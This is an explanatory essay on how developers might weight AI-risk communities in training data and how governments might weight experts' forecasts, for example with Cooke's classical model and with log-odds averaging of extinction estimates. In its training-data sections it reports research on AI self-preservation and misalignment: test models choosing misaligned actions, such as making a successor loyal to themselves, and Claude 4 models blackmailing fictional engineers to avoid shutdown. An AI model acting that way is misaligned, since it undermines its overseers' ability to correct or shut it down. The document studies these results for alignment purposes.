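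Repeating LessWrong's text in training matters less on subjects that the forum already dominates. If LessWrong supplied 80% of the text on an obscure idea in AI alignment, training on its text ten times instead of once would raise that share to 98%, but the model would learn the idea mostly from LessWrong either way.

A model also learns less from the tenth reading of a document than from the first. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared repeated text with the same amount of new text. For Wikipedia articles, training on everything twice was almost as good as training on new text, but heavier repetition was much worse. The effect varied a lot by subject. The forum's real influence would therefore probably be less than 53%, though the experiment measured how well models predicted unseen text, not which opinions they picked up.

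Repeating a community's text also amplifies its most prolific members. Five of LessWrong's 6,581 post authors wrote nearly 10% of its posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the most, with 1,048.

### What quality filters reward

An early study gave little reason to think that ordinary quality filters already favour the communities that reason best. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3. The filter learned to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and treated resemblance to the first group as quality.

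They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores, but these effects were modest. For example, the average score rose by one percentage point when the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher, and the schools' characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation. Subject and style mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five.

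The filter also failed to separate reliable news from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score about 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets they rated poorly, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. A filter like this could score a long, impersonal and mistaken paper about AI risk higher than a short, accurate forum post written in the first person.

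Newer filters are meant to select for educational value, but they still respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The three filters they tested rejected the original but accepted the rewrite for between 5% and 7% of the pages. Part of the problem came from the language models whose scores the filters were trained to copy. On 100 pages, many of them chosen because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a language model did.

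*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) suggests that such filters still produce better models mostly because they remove very bad pages. The pages they keep don't closely resemble the examples of good writing. The filters are therefore useful against spam but poorly suited to choosing between a careful safety essay and a careful ethics paper.

Developers may eventually filter much less. Mohri and colleagues trained models on small samples of Common Crawl, both unfiltered and filtered in five different ways. When the models were large enough and trained for long enough, the unfiltered text gave the best results. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models' beliefs were true. They also warned that false text written to look like good text could still do harm. If developers stop filtering, a community's influence will depend more on how much it writes.

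### When accurate text has unwanted effects

A developer choosing training text about AI risk may want the model to give people accurate answers about the danger and also to behave well itself. These aims can conflict, because a model trained on many accurate warnings about AI systems deceiving people may learn that deception is how AI systems behave.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The first was trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For the second, they replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile machines, about 9% of the pretraining text, with other documents. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents written by language models. One model's extra documents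 described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well in difficult situations.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario and offering two actions. In one scenario, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The extra documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, which the researchers had based on articles and other sources. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, the one that went against what its developers wanted.

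| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of good behaviour had a much larger effect than adding examples of bad behaviour. The bad examples raised the misalignment rate by six percentage points on questions that matched the added documents, and didn't raise it on other questions. Good examples also worked better than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues point out that their positive documents often showed an AI system considering a harmful action and deciding against it, whereas the model trained without text about AI had hardly encountered such choices.

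Companies train their models further before releasing them, which could erase these differences, so the researchers gave all four models the same additional training on conversations and on preferred answers. When they then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about aligned AI. The harm from the bad examples disappeared, and the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because knowing about bad behaviour made it easier to train away. However, some of the harm persisted when the researchers added bad examples only near the end of pretraining.

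Good examples also worked when added late. Adding half a billion tokens of them in the last 1% of pretraining led to a misalignment rate of 15.2% after the additional training, compared with 13.2% when about ten times as many were used throughout pretraining. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The researchers also couldn't afford to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. The experiment can't show how much safety researchers' writing contributed to the 45% figure, because the removed text included news and science fiction as well as technical work.

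Even so, a community's accuracy is not enough to justify giving its text more weight. Suppose safety researchers are right that advanced AI systems will tend to resist being shut down. Repeating their essays ten times in the training data might improve a model's understanding of the danger but make it slightly more likely to resist. Removing the essays could have the opposite effects. A better approach might be to keep the essays and add examples of AI systems that have the same incentive to resist but accept being shut down. Too many reassuring stories, however, could leave a model overconfident about AI safety. Tice and colleagues measured which actions the models chose, but not the probability they assigned to a catastrophe.

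### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic published the most detailed company account of this problem in May 2026. In tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats and had not prepared the models to act on their own with software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models acted as pretraining had taught them to expect an AI system to act.

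The researchers think those expectations most likely came from science fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is evidence that the models were playing a role. They did not separate the influence of fiction from that of essays about AI risk.

To remedy this, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic added training documents about the company's "constitution", which sets out how Claude should behave, and stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in tests on a smaller model the benefits lasted through later training that rewarded good behaviour. The company says it has used techniques from this research on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

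Another of their results suggests that developers may not have to choose between accurate beliefs and good behaviour. Training on three million tokens of conversations in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios much like the test. If a small amount of targeted training works this well, developers could choose text about AI risk mainly for its accuracy and deal with behaviour separately.

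No major developer is known to have disclosed how much weight it gives to safety forums, ethics papers or its own essays, so outsiders have to guess. Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were "incredibly secretive" about pretraining (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, 2025). In *Are LLMs being trained using LessWrong text?*, one forum member reports that Claude knew details of their posts without searching the web. Another wonders whether developers weight posts by their votes, which would favour opinions that are already popular on the forum.

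### Do models learn whom to trust?

Developers would have less need to weight communities if models worked out for themselves which sources were reliable. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using invented names for famous people. They gave a model statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each beginning with one of two meaningless tags, along with questions and answers about xyz. The answers always fitted the statements with the first tag and never those with the second.

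The model was then trained on new statements, each with one of the two tags, but without answers to check them against. In later tests, it was more likely to treat a statement as true if the statement had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. It remains puzzling that, in a more direct test, the model learned statements with a tag it had never seen even better than those with the reliable tag.

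This experiment treated a source as trustworthy if it helped the model predict other text. Predictive value is a good substitute for truth when the other text is true. But if thousands of blog posts repeat a forum's mistaken claim about AI, the forum will help the model predict those posts and so could seem reliable. A model also can't learn from any training text which community is right about catastrophe.

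Later studies suggest that consistency and repetition can matter more than a source's reputation. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that asserted false facts, then varied the people and institutions named in them. Swapping credible names for fictional ones, or removing them, made little difference. Models were more likely to treat a claim as true when the documents were consistent and stated it directly. If the same holds for pretraining, a community that repeats a single message could have more influence on a model than one whose members argue openly, even though open argument is often a sign of better reasoning.

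When models read documents to answer a question, the source of a claim affects their answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and found that they favored claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could be enough to reverse that preference.

An older idea is to check sources' facts directly. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used software at Google to extract 2.8 billion simple claims from the web, such as a person's nationality. Their method starts with a rough guess of each website's accuracy and uses it to estimate which claims are true. It then uses those results to improve the accuracy estimates, and repeats. The researchers scored 119 million pages this way.

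The scores were almost unrelated to popularity. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 ranked in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a site, but all 15 were in the less trustworthy half. Forums often scored poorly too. One question-and-answer site wrongly listed the actress Catherine Zeta-Jones, who was born in Wales, as being from New Zealand.

This method could catch a community that gets dates, authors and benchmark scores wrong. It would be little help in assessing the arguments that divide AI-risk communities, because "advanced AI will seek power" is not a simple fact that software can look up. A community could therefore earn a high score by being right about birthplaces and still be badly wrong about extinction. The method also relies partly on agreement between websites, and Dong and colleagues had not solved the problem of sites that copy from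 one another.

### Four options

| Option | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Give every document the same weight | Nobody has to judge the communities | Communities that write more have more influence |
| Give more weight to communities with better scores | Draws on forecasts and corrections that no single document contains | Promotes a good community's bad work |
| Weight each document separately | Can find good work in any community | The judge may reward a familiar style |
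| Label sources without changing their weight | Users can ask for a particular community's view | Ordinary answers still reflect the amount of text |

To weight training data by community, a developer needs a method for converting a community's score into the number of times to repeat its text, and nobody has one. If one community's average Brier score is 0.18 and another's is 0.20, those figures don't show whether to repeat the first community's text twice, ten times or not at all. The forecasts behind the score may also have little to do with the text. For example, repeating all of LessWrong because its members forecast AI benchmarks well would also repeat their posts about diets and dating.

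Weighting documents separately avoids this and is closer to what developers already do. *Olmo 3* (2025) set the amount of text for each topic and repeated higher-quality documents more often. In its tests, this repetition worked better than keeping everything above a fixed quality threshold. A developer could similarly fix the total amount of text about AI risk, then give more weight to documents whose sources support their claims and whose calculations are correct. Those qualities are harder to fake than tone, but language models can still misjudge arguments, and writers would have a reason to tailor their work to the model scoring it.

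There is some evidence for using labels, mostly that they make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that a 1.6-billion-parameter model could match the results of normal training with 33% less data when each document began with its web address. Users could also steer the model by putting a web address in their prompt. Scrambled addresses worked too, which suggests that labels help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together. A model could therefore learn what LessWrong authors tend to say without learning whether they are right.

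In *Beyond URLs* (2025), only specific labels, such as a full web address, sped up training, so labels such as "AI safety" and "AI ethics" may be too broad to do this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels could make models worse at handling short prompts, which could be a problem because many people ask short questions.

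### Entrenching one view

More than a billion people use AI, so a mistaken weight could spread one community's errors more widely than any forum or conference. If a company keeps secret how it weights communities, users can't allow for it the way newspaper readers can learn and allow for a paper's political leanings. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since they would be weighting criticism of themselves and essays by their own staff.

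The bias could grow over time, because people publish text written by models and developers train new models on it. Suppose a community supplies 10% of the text about AI risk, and each generation of models weights that text 1.5 times as heavily as the rest. In the worst case, each new corpus would reproduce the last model's mixture exactly. The ratio of the community's text to the rest would then grow by a factor of 1.5 each time, and its share would reach 46% after five generations. Real corpora include plenty of new human writing, which would slow this growth. But separate communities are less likely to share the same early mistake, and heavy use of a few similar models could still weaken that advantage.

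Defenders of weighting reply that unweighted text is biased too, because it favours whoever writes most. If the 1,770 ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected averaged 8,000 words each, they would contain about 14 million words, less than a tenth of the amount on LessWrong. Much of LessWrong isn't about AI, and ethics scholars also publish elsewhere, but there is no reason to think that how much each group writes reflects how well it reasons. The web as a whole is just as uneven. Gururangan and colleagues found that 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents in OpenWebText, a widely used training dataset.

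This reply is right that equal weights aren't neutral, but it doesn't show that a community's score would be a better guide. Giving each community an equal share wouldn't be neutral either. If a developer gave four communities 25% each and then decided to count one of them as two, that community's total share would rise to 40%. Smaller changes in weight would at least limit the damage from a mistake. Doubling the weight of a community that supplies 10% of the text on AI risk would raise its share to 18%, compared with 53% for a tenfold increase.

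A developer could also test the weights before using them. It could train small models on different data mixtures, have them forecast events that happened after the text was written, and give them behavioural tests like those in *Alignment Pretraining*. The results would show whether text from a particular community made models more accurate, better behaved or both. No one appears to have published such a comparison of AI-risk communities.

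*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) shows that small tests can mislead if they don't match the amount of repetition in the full training run. Suppose a developer plans to train on a trillion tokens and wants 0.2% of them to come from a forum with 200 million tokens. The model will train on the whole forum ten times. In a test with ten billion tokens, 0.2% is only 20 million, so the model would train on a tenth of the forum once. To match the repetition in the full run, the developer could pick two million of the forum's tokens and repeat them ten times.

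Even small tests take a lot of computing. Each main training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, and models the size of those it trained may be too weak to make forecasts worth scoring.

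## Weighting communities in advice to policymakers

Governments also weight AI-risk communities when they decide whom to appoint, consult and believe. Unlike companies choosing training data, they often publish whom they chose and why.

### How governments choose advisers

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The UK government chose the chair, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher who has often warned of catastrophic risks.

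Countries nominated both officials and researchers to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's list of members includes Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and a Brazilian professor of computer science. Panel members give technical feedback, but Bengio and the other experts who write the report control its content.

The UN began selecting its scientific panel on AI with an open call, which it says drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. *Open Call for Candidates* listed the criteria as outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The UN also promised to consider nominations from member states. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and the General Assembly appointed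 40 of them to three-year terms in February 2026.

Some governments invite everyone to contribute. In early 2025 the White House asked the public to comment on its upcoming AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. Officials still had to decide which to act on, and large companies can afford to write longer and more polished comments than most citizens.

None of these procedures includes a published test of how well people predict AI's progress or effects. Scientists who have made important discoveries are more likely to be nominated, but many of the researchers who didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem until the 2050s were also experts by that standard.

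### Cooke's classical model

The best-developed way to weight experts by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke began developing at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. Analysts first give the experts test questions from their field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

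If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value. To measure the difference between these shares and the actual ones, the analysts calculate

T = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where M is the number of questions, sₖ is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and pₖ is the expected share. The calibration score, C, is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

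With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one answer falls below the low value, four fall in each of the middle intervals, and one falls above the high value. If the counts are three, two, two and three, the expert was badly overconfident and scores about 0.002.

People can be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the analysts also calculate an information score, I. It is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the plausible range. An expert's weight is then

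wᵢ = (Cᵢ × Iᵢ) / Σ (Cⱼ × Iⱼ)

for everyone whose calibration score is at or above a cutoff, and zero for everyone else. The table uses invented scores from TU Delft's *The information score of the DM*, with a cutoff of 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 0.339 | 43% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 0.443 | 57% |

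Expert A gives the narrowest ranges but is so overconfident that the ranges are useless. B has a better calibration score than C but gets less weight, because C's forecasts are much more informative. Analysts often try several cutoffs and keep the one that gives the best combined forecast on the test questions. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) defend this against the complaint that it discards experts, arguing that an expert with zero weight has usually contributed knowledge that other experts also had.

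### Does it beat equal weighting?

Cooke's method nearly always wins when analysts judge it on the same questions they used to set the weights. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that it beat equal weights in 76 of 78 such studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier comparison in which it won 44 times out of 45. But the researchers scored the forecasts with the same formula that set the weights, calibration multiplied by information, and this may have favoured Cooke's method.

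A fairer test sets the weights with some questions and scores the forecasts on others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts in total. For a study with ten questions, they set the weights using eight and tested them on the other two, repeating this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies.

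The gain from performance weighting came from more informative forecasts, while calibration got slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 under equal weights. Cooke was testing his own method, and he scored the results by multiplying calibration by information. A government that mainly wants to avoid overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the experts differed in skill or only in luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts whose scores could differ only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce this result in two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the panels, the experts may not have differed in any lasting way.

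The choice of weights should matter most when some advisers are much worse than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) supports this with language models in place of human experts. Equal averaging did well when all the models were strong, but was fragile when the group included unreliable ones. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's method to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that it can improve on equal weights, but is not guaranteed in advance to do so.

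The tests are also short, usually 10 to 15 questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's suggestion that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Calibration scores are also less reliable when the test questions are related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that one surprise affecting many questions can make a perfectly calibrated expert look incompetent. In some simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of such experts rejected 68%. Calleo also estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social-science studies provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

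Nearly every group, including AI experts, recently underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If everyone has a terrible calibration score, Cooke's formula can give almost all the weight to whoever did least badly. Two experts with equal information scores and calibration scores of 0.0001 and 0.000001 would get 99% and 1% of the weight, though neither deserves much trust. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are probably a much better choice in such cases.

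### Combining two estimates of extinction

Suppose a government wants a single estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar give the XPT medians as 3% for 29 domain experts and 0.38% for 88 superforecasters. Giving the two groups equal weight produces

(3% + 0.38%) / 2 = 1.69%

"Equal weight" can mean equal weight for each group or for each person. If each person counts equally, the superforecasters get 75% of the weight because there are three times as many of them as people in the other group. The weighted average of the two medians is then 1.03%.

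The government could also average log-odds instead of probabilities. It would convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), take the natural logarithm, average the logarithms, and convert the result back to a probability. The odds here are 0.0309 and 0.0038, and with equal weights the combined odds are

√(0.0309 × 0.0038) ≈ 0.0109

or a probability of about 1.07%. The table shows the results of both methods with three sets of weights.

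| Weight on domain experts | Weight on superforecasters | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 2.48% | 1.99% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.90% | 0.58% |

With equal weights, averaging log-odds instead of probabilities lowers the estimate by more than a third. Getting the same result by averaging probabilities would require cutting the experts' weight from 50% to about 27%. If a government had decided to license large AI training runs only if the risk was at least 1.5%, its statisticians' choice of averaging method would determine whether it licensed them.

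Averaging probabilities makes sense if one group has the right estimate and nobody knows which. Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both groups are making noisy estimates of the same risk and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. Averaging log-odds also gives the same result whether the groups update on shared evidence before or after someone combines their estimates.

The weakness of averaging log-odds is that an estimate very close to zero can pull the average far below a much higher estimate. For extinction by 2030, the XPT medians were 0.02% for experts and 0.0001% for superforecasters. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.01%, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.0014%, about a seventh of that. The log-odds figure depends heavily on whether superforecasters meant one in a million or one in 100,000, and people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart.

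Using each group's median also affects the result. A quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of at least 12% and another quarter at least 3%, so their mean must be at least 3.75%, even if everyone else said zero. A government that used means instead of medians would therefore have a higher estimate for the experts before choosing any weights.

Cooke and colleagues describe a study that shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. The study's 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533. When the analysts instead combined the experts' full probability distributions and took the median of the result, they got close to 200, whether or not they weighted the experts by performance.

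The same pattern appeared across 570 questions. The typical error from averaging experts' middle values was 1.65 times the error from combining their full distributions with performance weights, and 1.46 times the error from combining them with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using full distributions, and only a little from the performance weights. An adviser with limited time might do more good by asking experts for full distributions than by testing them to set weights.

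The XPT provides no obvious reason to choose weights of 80% and 20%, because the experts forecast AI test results better but may not forecast extinction better. An adviser could give the government both medians, explain why the groups disagree, and show how the combined estimate changes with the weights.

### Who would gain and lose influence

Supporters of performance weights hope to reduce the influence of status and lobbying. A company executive, a famous professor and an unknown forecaster would all take the same test, and none could improve their score by lobbying. This would make a difference because Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience and reputation among peers rarely identify the best forecasters. Experts can also agree to the method before they take the test, which makes it harder for those who do badly to call it unfair.

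Lobbyists might instead try to influence the choice of test questions. Cooke and colleagues say that experts in an ice-sheet study spent more time agreeing on the best questions than finding them. Communities that argue about AI would have much more reason to fight over the choice. Safety researchers might want questions about AI systems that resist being shut down, ethics scholars about discrimination, and companies about how useful their products are.

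A bigger problem is finding test questions that resemble the real one. Hanea and Nane consider it best to test experts on predictions about the same subject, and a last resort to test them on known facts about a related one. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) tested experts on past changes in food prices before using their forecasts. Other researchers, studying a parasite that had infected a new species of oyster, had no earlier data on that combination, so they asked about related parasites and oysters.

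There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI, and it is hard to say what would count as a related case. Questions about AI accidents might be more closely related than questions about benchmarks, but serious accidents are rare. *Expert Elicitation* describes a more general problem, which is that governments need experts most when data are missing, and that is also when experts' accuracy is hardest to check.

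The question format is also a problem, because Cooke's model works mainly with quantities, such as prices or numbers of infections, while extinction either happens or doesn't. Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used the model's version for yes-or-no questions, and that this version needs many more test questions to be reliable. They also see no reason to assume that people who do well on one type of task will do well on another. Performance weights would be better suited to estimating how many jobs AI will replace by 2028 than to estimating the chance of extinction.

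Tests could also exclude people whom AI affects. A worker whose employer uses software to monitor staff may know a lot about its effects but have no practice at giving 5% and 95% values. If the government listened only to people who passed the test, it might never learn about a problem the experts hadn't thought to ask about. Better questions would help, since the worker might outscore a computer scientist on how often such software makes mistakes. But even a worker who did badly would have a legitimate interest in the decision.

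### Separating facts from values

Advisers can keep such people involved by weighting only factual estimates and leaving value judgements open to everyone. Suppose a government is considering a licensing rule for advanced AI. The weighted estimates are that the rule would cost $10 billion and reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people from 1% to 0.8%. The expected number of lives saved is 0.002 × 1,000,000, or 2,000, so the rule would cost $5 million per life saved.

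Good forecasters may deserve more say about the estimates of $10 billion and 0.2 percentage points, but their record gives them no special authority on whether $5 million is too much to spend, or whether the government should spend it on people AI is already harming instead. Elected politicians can make those choices after hearing from the public and giving each citizen's views equal weight.

The International AI Safety Report already makes this kind of division. *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not endorse any particular policy, and the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) describes its purpose as providing scientific information to support policymaking. The report does not weight the experts by performance, but it leaves governments to decide how much risk to accept.

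Questions of fact are hard to separate from questions of value, because people use their values to decide which facts to collect. If officials ask only about deaths and costs, the experts' estimates will leave out privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power. Members of the public should therefore help choose which outcomes the experts estimate, as well as comment on the results.

Experts' values can also affect their estimates. Someone who considers a false alarm much less harmful than a missed catastrophe may report a higher probability than they believe, to be safe. Proper scoring rules discourage this when the outcome will be known soon, but are much less effective for forecasts about 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on anyone's estimate of extinction risk, so they could accept performance weights for estimates of costs and near-term effects and still reject them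 for extinction risk.

### How much forecasts have influenced policy

Cooke's model has helped officials make decisions in other fields. Cooke and colleagues say it was a key source of advice during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and that nuclear regulators and the World Health Organization have also used it. Experts in those fields could often draw on years of measurements, which nobody has for AI catastrophe.

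Evidence that forecasts have changed AI policy is much weaker. In *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive writes that the institute has advised senior American national-security officials, informed research at American and British agencies, and influenced AI companies' rules about which safeguards they need as their models become more capable. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't check what the officials and companies would have done otherwise.

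The clearest public example involves a funder rather than a government. The institute's chief executive says the XPT helped persuade Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks, because participants expected AI to master most existing ones within a few years. Coefficient Giving's public announcement cites the tournament. The chief executive also says major reports for policymakers, including the International AI Safety Report, cite the institute's work. Such citations show that the writers thought the forecasts worth mentioning, but not that any government acted on them.

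One reader replied that the companies' safety rules are weak or ignored, and that the institute might have made them worse because superforecasters underestimate the danger. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues more broadly that funders have spent enough on forecasting to expect concrete benefits by now. Confidential successes would partly answer this argument, but the institute has shared the evidence mainly with its own funders.

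The chief executive concedes that the impact has been "far from the dream I've long had for it", and describes several unsolved problems. Researchers have struggled to identify people who forecast AI accurately, and to match forecasting questions to the decisions officials face. Ordinary forecasting platforms often lack the kinds of experts governments trust, and officials can't easily cite these platforms in reports.

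LEAP might help with the first and last of these problems. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP's organisers deliberately recruited prominent experts whom policymakers would probably consult. The organisers are now trying to identify the panel's best AI forecasters. A government could use the results to choose between well-known advisers, or to decide how much to rely on economists, who strongly influence policy on AI's economic effects. Some AI researchers think economists badly underestimate those effects, and LEAP's questions about work and growth will partly test this.

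The forecasts that officials find most useful may be the hardest to score. The chief executive says officials often want to know how much a particular safeguard would reduce a risk, such as AI-assisted hacking. Nobody can score these forecasts in the usual way, and the same is true of forecasts about a pause in AI development. But forecasters could build a record by predicting the effects of safeguards that governments introduce in some places before others, because researchers can compare the results across those places.
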